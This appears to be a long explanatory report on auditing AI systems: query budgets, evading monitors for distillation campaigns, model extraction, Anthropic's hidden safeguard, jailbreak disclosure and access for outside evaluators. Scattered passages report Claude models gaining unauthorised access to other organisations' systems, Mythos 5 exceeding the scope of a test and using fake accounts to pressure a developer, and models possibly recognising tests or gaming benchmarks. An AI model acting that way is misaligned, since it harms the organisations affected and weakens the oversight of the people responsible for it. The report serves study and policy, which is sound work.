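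Khilar tested what an operator can learn from the questions when nothing else links the accounts that ask them. The test added 50 colluding accounts, each about as active as an ordinary one, to real ChatGPT conversations. Each week, the monitor looked for a group of accounts more unusual than any group of ordinary users in past weeks.

The table compares two versions of the monitor. The basic version is influenced by how unusual each account is, while the improved version checks only whether accounts depart from normal traffic in the same direction. Khilar finalized both designs before testing them on 17 new weeks of data.

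| Traffic | Weeks with an alarm, basic monitor | Weeks with an alarm, improved monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No added campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Distillation with questions from a mathematics dataset | 86% | 100% |
| The same, half hidden among ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% |
| Distillation with real users' prompts, weighted towards mathematics | 0% | 4% |
| Honest mathematics benchmark, run from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% |

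At a false-alarm rate of 1.9%, an operator that runs the test weekly would get about one false alarm a year. But that figure doesn't include honest benchmarking, which set off the alarm as often as distillation did. The monitor detects coordinated interest in a topic, and a customer who compares models on 1,000 mathematics problems shows the same interest as a distiller.

The colluders also made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test. In larger populations, where they were 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version that detected them reliably while keeping false alarms low. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. When a campaign grew slowly, the monitor came to treat it as normal traffic, and the improved version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%.

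Monitoring works much better in combination with other evidence. When Khilar assumed that the operator knew a campaign's size and had already identified 30% of its accounts, the similarity of their questions was enough to find 96–100% of all the accounts involved.

### How much does evasion cost a distiller?

Even imperfect monitoring is useful if it forces distillers to ask less valuable questions. Khilar trained a small model with little mathematical ability on 3,000 answers from each type of campaign. The model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose by 10.4 percentage points when trained on answers from the easily detected campaign, but by only 4.4 points when trained on answers from the best campaign that escaped every monitor. These results come from one small model and two training runs.

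Disguised questions worked as well as obvious ones when the student already had the skill and only needed to learn how to present its answers. This may explain why *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a less encouraging result with a more capable student. Two detectors recognised a method that generated its own questions from templates, but a simpler method that used ready-made questions looked largely like ordinary traffic. In a separate comparison of copying methods, students trained on ready-made questions were slightly more accurate, at 61.1% compared with 59.1%. A distiller with a capable student may therefore lose no accuracy by choosing the less conspicuous method.

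Relays are the hardest case because a reseller's customers keep writing natural questions, and the reseller can save the answers for training. Khilar proved a limit for campaigns whose traffic follows exactly the statistical pattern of a group of honest users. If such a group appears in a share π of weeks and the operator accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, the monitor can detect the campaign in at most α/π of weeks. With a 1% limit on false alarms and an honest group that appears one week in ten, that limit is 10%. Real relays may differ detectably from ordinary users, for example by mixing many people's conversations in one account, but Khilar didn't test this.

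### A limit on what observation can prove

In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) asked whether any defence that only observes queries could come with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee would have to cover what he calls completeness, meaning that honest users can query freely, and soundness, meaning that the defence catches anyone whose queries would let them reverse-engineer the model.

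He proved that an efficient defence of this kind can't provide both for every model that a decision tree of reasonable (polynomial) size can compute. In the proof, the attacker can choose queries that no efficient observer can distinguish from honest ones, and has secret information that makes the answers useful. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance, so there is no step-by-step search to detect.

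The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography called Learning Parity with Noise, which concerns a secret string of ones and zeros. Someone repeatedly picks random positions in the string and announces whether the number of ones there is odd or even, but some of the announcements are wrong. Cryptographers believe these errors make it extremely hard to work out the secret, which would be easy to find without them. Karchmer's result needs a strong version of this assumption.

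The theorem leaves an operator with several options. It doesn't cover defences that use payment records or identity checks, or that alter the answers. It also doesn't show that every model is easy to copy covertly, or that the attack is affordable against a commercial language model. Honest queries in the proof follow a simple mathematical distribution, but the words in a real question depend heavily on one another. The operator may also be satisfied with catching most distillers, which needs no guarantee. Khilar's tests show this is sometimes possible when the distillers are careless.

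### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with a 319-page system card describing its tests and risks. New classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. If one flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

Anthropic treated requests for help with developing frontier language models differently. Fable 5 would still reply, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for example by modifying the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic originally wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", in a passage reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). It expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Distillation had a separate safeguard that was visible from the start,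 though some coverage described the hidden safeguards as a defence against distillation.

Anthropic gave separate reasons for restricting these requests and for hiding the restriction. In its *System Card* (2026), the company expressed concern about helping other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted a technical barrier against those most willing to break the terms. Its examples were narrow, such as building the infrastructure to train very large models.

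Anthropic gave its reason for the secrecy only after the protests. Willison quotes it as saying, "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Making them robust takes time, and Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly. It said that a hidden safeguard could target requests more narrowly and would produce very few false positives.

The argument about probing makes sense, because a quietly weakened answer doesn't reveal whether the classifier flagged the attempt. A searcher could still compare the quality of different answers, but that is slower and less certain. However, honest users lose the same information. A researcher whose training code ran badly couldn't tell whether Fable 5 had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened its answer. Nobody could report a false positive they didn't know about, so outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's claim that there were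 few.

Goldman (2026) collected the objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that the restriction would also hinder people using AI to study diseases such as cancer.

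Some of these objections are to the secrecy, and others are to the restriction. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but calls hiding it a serious mistake. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction too.

Anthropic dropped the secrecy within about two days. It told Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Its apps now send flagged requests to an Opus model and notify the user, and developers who use the API get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction and warned Goldman that users might experience more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

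Anthropic's own tests give some idea of how often Fable 5's visible safeguards interrupt legitimate work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, 20.9% of attempts triggered a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity and biology safeguards. An outside tester can count these interruptions and report them alongside the score. If the safeguards were hidden, the tester would see only a lower score and might conclude that the model was worse at coding.

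## What can an auditor establish by queries alone?

An auditor can get a good estimate of how often a system does something from a modest number of queries. Showing that the system never does it is much harder, especially if the company doesn't want the auditor to discover the behavior.

### Estimating an average

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a lender approves two groups at different rates. It draws applications at random from each group, submits them and counts the approvals. With *n* applications per group, the 95% margin of error for the gap is at most

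1.96 × √(0.25/*n* + 0.25/*n*)

where 0.25 is the largest possible variance of a yes-or-no answer, reached when half of the applicants are approved. Setting the margin to 5 percentage points gives *n* ≈ 770, or 1,540 queries in all. If the approval rates are near 10%, about 280 per group are enough.

The formula doesn't include the model's size, so the same 1,540 queries would be enough for the lender's three-number model or for a frontier language model that reads loan applications. Narrowing the margin from 5 points to 1 takes 25 times as many queries, about 38,400. An overall gap of zero can also hide opposite gaps among younger and older applicants. A regulator that wants a 5-point margin within each of ten age bands needs 1,540 queries per band, or 15,400 in total.

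When a failure is common, a few dozen trials can expose it. In August 2026 AISI reported on a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had switched on internet access, which was then its normal practice, and the model ran without its cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between 11% and 35%, which is not rare even at the low end.

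### Ruling out a rare failure

If a system fails with probability *p* on each random query, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* queries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 30,000 queries, this is about 5%. An auditor who sees no failures in 30,000 queries can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 10,000. A service that answers 100 million questions a day could pass this test and still fail about 10,000 times a day. The lowest failure rate an auditor can rule out is inversely proportional to the number of queries, so ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million queries.

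Some serious failures are rarer still. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth after staff assembling transcripts for METR, a group that evaluates AI models and their risks, noticed a batch that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as severe.

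If such incidents happened at random at that rate, about 1 in 120 million, an outsider would need about 360 million queries for a 95% chance of seeing one. But all four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, in which Claude was told it had no internet access but had some because of a misconfiguration. An auditor who recreated that situation might need far fewer attempts, but would have to know about it first.

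Random sampling is weakest against an adversary, who doesn't choose inputs at random. A universal jailbreak may be a single text among more than anyone could ever send. A random sample of AISI's harmful biology questions would have made Constitutional Classifiers look very safe, and AISI found its jailbreak only by searching for it. An auditor looking for such jailbreaks has to search as an attacker would. If the search fails, the auditor has learned only that one method with one budget didn't work.

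### The auditor's budget and the attacker's

| Task | System | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Measure an approval gap to within 5 points | Any | 1,540 |
| Rule out random failures above 1 in 10,000 | Any | 30,000 |
| Copy from scores | Lender's two-feature model | 3 |
| Copy from labels | Linear model with 100 features | About 1,000 |
| Find a universal jailbreak | Constitutional Classifiers | About 660,000 |
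| Distil (three companies' campaigns) | Claude | Over 16 million |

Auditing a simple scoring rule takes more queries than copying it, so any query cap high enough for a regulator to sample a lender's decisions is also high enough for someone to reconstruct the lender's model.

With a frontier model the order is reversed. The 1,540 queries for an audit of averages are about 0.2% of the number used in AISI's search and 0.01% of the exchanges in the distillation campaigns. An operator could therefore allow many such audits without supplying enough answers for a search or a distillation campaign of that size. A query cap at that level wouldn't stop attacks that need fewer queries, such as PAIR, and it would rule out a thorough audit of the model's worst-case behavior.

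### Choosing the queries

Random sampling does not use what the auditor knows about the model. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) studied auditors who know what type of model the company has, see only labels, and choose each query based on the answers so far. They measure fairness by demographic parity, which compares approval rates between two groups. They also assume that the auditor has many applicants' records, without the decisions, and so can calculate the difference in approval rates for any model it can specify.

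Take the lender's boundary again, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ = 0.5. With binary searches along the income axis and the debt axis, the auditor finds that the boundary crosses them at 0.25 and −0.5. That takes about 20 queries, plus a few to find starting points. The distance from the average applicant to the boundary is then

1/√(1/0.25² + 1/0.5²) ≈ 0.22

Suppose that in one group the two features are independent and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lender approves the 41% of that group who fall beyond the boundary. If a second group has the same spread but an average income 0.5 lower, its average member is 0.67 from the boundary and the lender approves 25%. The auditor can calculate this 16-percentage-point gap in approval rates almost exactly from 20 queries.

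But the auditor got this result by finding the boundary and can now predict the lender's decision for any applicant, so in this example the efficient audit is also an extraction. Yan and Zhang proved that this is hard to avoid for linear models when the groups follow bell curves. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of queries any method needs is the smaller of *d*, the number of features, and 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Learning the boundary is best when the model has few features, while random sampling, which reveals much less about how the model works, is best when it has many. If learning the boundary takes ten queries per feature, the two approaches need the same number of queries at about 150 features for a 5-point margin of error, and at about 3,800 for a 1-point margin.

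In principle, an auditor can estimate a model's gap without learning enough to copy the model exactly. Yan and Zhang also describe a strategy in which the auditor keeps track of every model consistent with the answers so far and chooses the query that best narrows the range of possible gaps in the worst case. The auditor can stop when all the remaining candidates have gaps within 2ε of one another, even if they disagree about many individual applicants, whereas someone who wants an exact copy has to continue until only one candidate is left. Even approximating the best next query is computationally intractable, so Yan and Zhang designed a randomised version that is practical but can need more queries.

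Later work tries to widen the separation. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024) estimates fairness and robustness without reconstructing the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* considers an auditor who wants to predict how a model's treatment of particular people compares across several groups, rather than only estimate an average gap. In the worst case, the number of queries needed grows with the complexity of the comparisons the model might produce, however well the auditor chooses the queries.

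### Changing the model after the audit

An accurate estimate can become wrong if the company changes its model after the audit. In Yan and Zhang's example, the auditor has queried the model about half of a group of applicants. If the company's type of model is flexible enough to produce any combination of decisions, the company can switch to one that gives the same answers for that half and any answers the company chooses for the rest. The measured gap can then move by up to 50 points, even though every answer the auditor received stays the same.

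An audit is manipulation-proof if every model consistent with the answers has a gap close to the auditor's estimate. Twenty labels nearly determine the lender's line, so the lender can't move it much without changing an answer it has already given. A model that can treat each applicant separately has no such constraint. A handful of random queries may be enough to estimate its present gap roughly, but guaranteeing that the estimate will hold if the lender later changes its other answers takes a number of queries proportional to the size of the group.

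*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) shows more generally that if a company's models can fit any data, no way of choosing queries gives a better manipulation-proof estimate of demographic parity than random sampling. Large neural networks come fairly close to being able to fit any data. Active auditing therefore saves the most queries on small, rigid models, which are also the easiest to copy, and may save none on large ones.

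### Recognising the auditor

A company can also cheat during the audit. Suppose a lender approves 60% of one group and 40% of a second, and recognises the regulator's applications because they all come from one account. If it approves an extra 154 of the regulator's 770 applications from the second group, the regulator measures a gap of zero, while everyone else gets the same decisions as before. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the lender could change more answers.

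*Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies this kind of manipulation when a company needs a certificate to deploy its model and the auditor can check only a limited set of records. It derives lower bounds on how much manipulation can go undetected.

Most documented cases of audits going wrong are less clear-cut than deliberate deception. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) mentions a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. In other cases, companies repeatedly delayed access to data they had promised, failed to provide data the law required, or handed over data with errors that undermined published research. All of this could happen without any intent to deceive, and an auditor can't easily tell from the outside whether it was deliberate.

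Auditors can try to avoid special treatment by making their queries look like ordinary traffic, with many accounts, natural timing and realistic inputs. Distillers do the same to avoid detection. An operator that gets better at spotting coordinated accounts will therefore also get better at spotting auditors, and a dishonest operator could use the same software to treat auditors better than other users.

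### Reasons that nobody can check

An auditor might ask the system to explain its decisions. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compared a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away for a discriminatory reason but gives an acceptable one. They proved that a single explanation can't rule out such a lie. Their proof constructs an attack that hides the discriminatory features from the person asking, and they also implemented the attack.

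Suppose the lender secretly refuses everyone from one district. It turns down a woman who lives there and tells her that her debt, 0.4, is above its limit of 0.3. This explanation is consistent with the only decision she can see. If the lender approved someone from another district with a debt of 0.5, that approval would show that the explanation was false, but she would have to find that person.

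An auditor with query access can test whether an applicant's district affects a lender's decision by submitting the same application twice and changing only the district. If the decision changes, the district affected it, whatever reason the lender gives. Paired queries like these are probably the most useful thing black-box access offers a fairness auditor, but they depend on the lender treating the auditor's applications like everyone else's.

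Explanations from language models can also be false without any intention to mislead. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the explanations these models give for their decisions tend not to be faithful to their actual reasoning.

### When the model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently when tested, even if everyone at the company is honest. It may notice signs that a situation is artificial, such as a conveniently unguarded password, and act more carefully than it would in real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

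XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer during AISI's test. AISI and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models did better because training had improved them or because they had detected the evaluation. Both explanations predict a clean result in the test, but they predict different behaviour outside it, so repeating the same test can't settle the question. More realistic tests or evidence from the model's internal activity might help.

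Training can cause a similar problem. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. She also thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. If she is right, an auditor with unlimited queries would still have no agreed test for this.

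### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that query access alone isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The main assumption in the sampling calculations above is that future inputs will resemble the sample, but an attacker will deliberately choose inputs that don't. Queries can show that a failure exists, but they provide little evidence about its cause or about whether a fix has removed it.

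One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. A black-box auditor can tell the model that the user is conservative, then that the user is liberal, and compare the answers over many examples. A white-box auditor can also check whether the model's internal signals differ between the two cases. If no classifier can distinguish the cases from those signals, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way than any number of similar answers.

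An auditor who can fine-tune the model may find that a few harmful examples restore an ability that safety training had suppressed. This matters if the weights could leak or customers can fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" material, such as training data, reveals other problems. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked, and that no one could have reliably catalogued by questioning a model.

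Query access is often enough to find out whether a determined outsider can break a product, and it tests the product with all its filters in place. Casper and colleagues concede that several black-box attacks are competitive against language models, and that people writing prompts by hand are among the most effective attackers. Later jailbreak searches strengthen the case. Using only GPT-4's text output, TAP did far better against the model than prompts developed with gradients on an open model, and AISI's search succeeded with only one bit of information per query.

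One can also question how much an auditor gains from white-box access. In 2024 Casper and colleagues wrote that methods for reading a model's internal signals are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains an open challenge. An auditor with a frontier model's weights can't prove that the model is safe either, and sharing the weights adds a security risk for the company.

This reply seems right about finding failures but much weaker about ruling them out. An immature tool can still provide evidence that no query can, as in the sycophancy example, and an auditor with white-box access can also run every black-box test. The reply also barely weakens the case for outside-the-box access, because documents and logs don't require anyone to interpret a neural network, and for some questions they are the only evidence. Even critics of Casper and colleagues could accept their more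 modest conclusion that auditors should state what access they had, because nobody can interpret the results properly without knowing this.

### What METR learned from withheld evidence

Anthropic argued in its August risk report that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

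Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

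Queries could have supplied some of this information, since outside testers can measure what a model can do if it isn't deliberately underperforming. But the report's account of monitoring covers Anthropic's checks on its own internal use of its models, and a customer can't tell from Claude's answers whether those checks missed something. To find out, the reviewers needed a few examples the company had withheld, not the model's weights.

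METR's other reviews have relied on similar material. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided unredacted drafts and other internal materials, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access had let it make a more recent statement bounding the risk at AI companies without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects.

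Deep access doesn't always produce a clear answer. In November METR published two further documents based on extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

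METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

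## Who should get which kind of access, and on what terms?

METR saw Anthropic's internal evidence because the company agreed to show it, and few outsiders can negotiate the same access. Others test a system as ordinary customers, rely on a regulator or join a program the developer runs, commonly a bug bounty, in which a company pays people who find flaws and report them privately.

| Arrangement | Who may ask | What they see | Who watches | What they may publish |
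|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | Any customer | The finished product's answers | The operator, which can close accounts | Anything, though the testing itself may breach the terms of use |
| Vetted research | Approved researchers | Data, or a model with fewer restrictions | The operator, sometimes with a regulator | Usually the findings, without confidential details |
| Contracted audit | An organisation the developer chooses | Whatever the contract allows, up to internal models and documents | The developer | Whatever the contract allows, often after a delay |
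| Regulator's powers | Officials and the experts they appoint | Whatever the law lets them demand | Courts | Often little, because officials must protect trade secrets |
| Bug bounty | Accepted applicants or, in some schemes, anyone | Usually the finished product | The developer, which also grades the findings | Often nothing without the developer's consent |

The company being tested can refuse or end most of these arrangements, and only a regulator or a researcher with a legal right to data can compel it to give access.

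### European law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a similar legal right, but to obtain data rather than to query a system. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. If the coordinator approves, the platform must supply data for research into "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content. Detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025.

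A platform can object that a request endangers its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to meet the researcher's needs. The article doesn't entitle researchers to send their own inputs. They might learn which videos a recommendation system showed to teenagers last month, but they couldn't test what it would show a made-up teenage user. Such data is of little use for finding a decision boundary, but it also doesn't allow the paired tests that make query access useful to fairness auditors. A chatbot falls under the article only if it is a designated service or part of one.

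Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives a regulator the right to query. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, when the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies with the Act. The office can also investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, already tests released models for governments, including the AI Office.

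Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act offers more to independent evaluators, though signing it is voluntary. Under its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models promise free access for outside evaluators who look for problems after release. These evaluators should be able to query the most capable versions of a model, read its reasoning traces and test the versions with the fewest safeguards. The developer promises not to sue them or close their accounts, provided they don't disrupt the service, misuse customers' data or use their findings to threaten anyone. The developer can normally delay publication of the findings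 by no more than 30 business days.

This is probably the most generous query access that any current rules grant, but the developer still selects the evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A common objection to compulsory outside assessment is that there aren't yet enough qualified assessors. Tlaie and Farrell accept that this is a real problem, but argue that delay would let weak standards become established and harder to reform. They suggest starting with the most capable models and the riskiest uses. EU law already requires outside assessment of high-risk medical devices, and assessors often review their algorithms and training data.

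### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and a committee of independent directors receives everyone's reports.

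None of these layers specifies whether the auditor may query a model, examine its weights or publish anything. The accord creates no new legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

In early December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, in the White House's wording (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They must also have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could apparently meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has seen only the public product.

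Some of the six had already allowed much more. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning traces, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to see the safety information it can't make public and to publish reasoned conclusions. It also says they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and Accenture as well.

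OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

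NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors. He also finds it plausible that the pilot satisfies the accord, which requires little.

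The contracts also determine what the public learns. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If it finds no problems, readers will at least be able to tell whether there were none or its access was too limited to find them.

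### Legal protection for good-faith testing

People who test a model without a contract to do so risk losing their accounts or being sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' terms of use deter research the public needs. The terms forbid misuse, so a researcher may have to break them to test whether a model can produce harmful material. Midjourney suspended an artist who was testing whether its image generator reproduced scenes from films.

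Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend researchers' accounts. They suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet the researchers, because a company that selects its own critics may favour friendly ones. Researchers who lost an account could also appeal to someone independent.

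Attackers might call themselves researchers to claim a legal safe harbour. Longpre and colleagues answer that it would protect only people who meet its conditions, and that a court could still decide afterwards whether someone had met them. To claim the protection, an attacker would have to report the jailbreak to the developer, who could then block it. The safe harbour would also do little for people who already use false names and operate from countries where a lawsuit is unlikely to reach them.

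A technical safe harbour, which exempts researchers from bans, would be much more useful to an attacker than a legal one. AISI's search against OpenAI's classifier, for example, used accounts that were exempt from bans. If anyone could get an exemption by claiming to do research, operators would lose one of their better defences. It therefore makes sense to offer legal protection to everyone who follows published rules, but exemption from bans only to people who have been vetted.

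### Where to send a jailbreak

A researcher who finds a jailbreak also needs a safe way to report it, because publishing it immediately could help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both writers find jailbreaks or lead people who do, so they have a personal interest in better terms for outside testers, but they quote the companies' rules, which anyone can check.

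| Company | Route for a jailbreak report | Terms or result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Applicants need acceptance and must sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | A separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid, with no confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI | A bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Applicants need acceptance and must sign a confidentiality agreement |
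| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in the product | No way to describe the method, and no guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | A report of a universal jailbreak in October 2025 got only an automatic reply |
| Meta | None, because its vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks | – |

The confidentiality terms are broad. Anthropic's bounty forbids participants to discuss "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without its consent. OpenAI's terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a company needs time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, but these terms have no end date. A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, and a researcher who reports it to one may not be free to warn the others or tell a government.

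Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead.

Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, described below, gives their reply some support because it blocked one reported technique within weeks.

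They also suspect that companies ignore reports because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them. As evidence, they note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited developers' liability, though it later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that liability explains any company's silence about jailbreaks. SpaceXAI's safety team, for example, may not have read its email.

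Even well-connected testers have limited influence. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, and Gleave reports that the developers listen but dispute the severity of findings and decide for themselves when to fix them. Each company grades reports by criteria it usually keeps private, and a serious grade embarrasses the company. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI has opened a public bounty for safety problems in AI agents, such as hidden instructions on a web page that take control of an agent.

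### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a disputed jailbreak report led the US government to take a model off the market. Anthropic had just dropped Fable 5's hidden safeguard when it received an export control order on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or its less restricted version, Mythos 5.

Anthropic switched Fable and Mythos off for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown the next day in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

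The evidence came from Amazon researchers who, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

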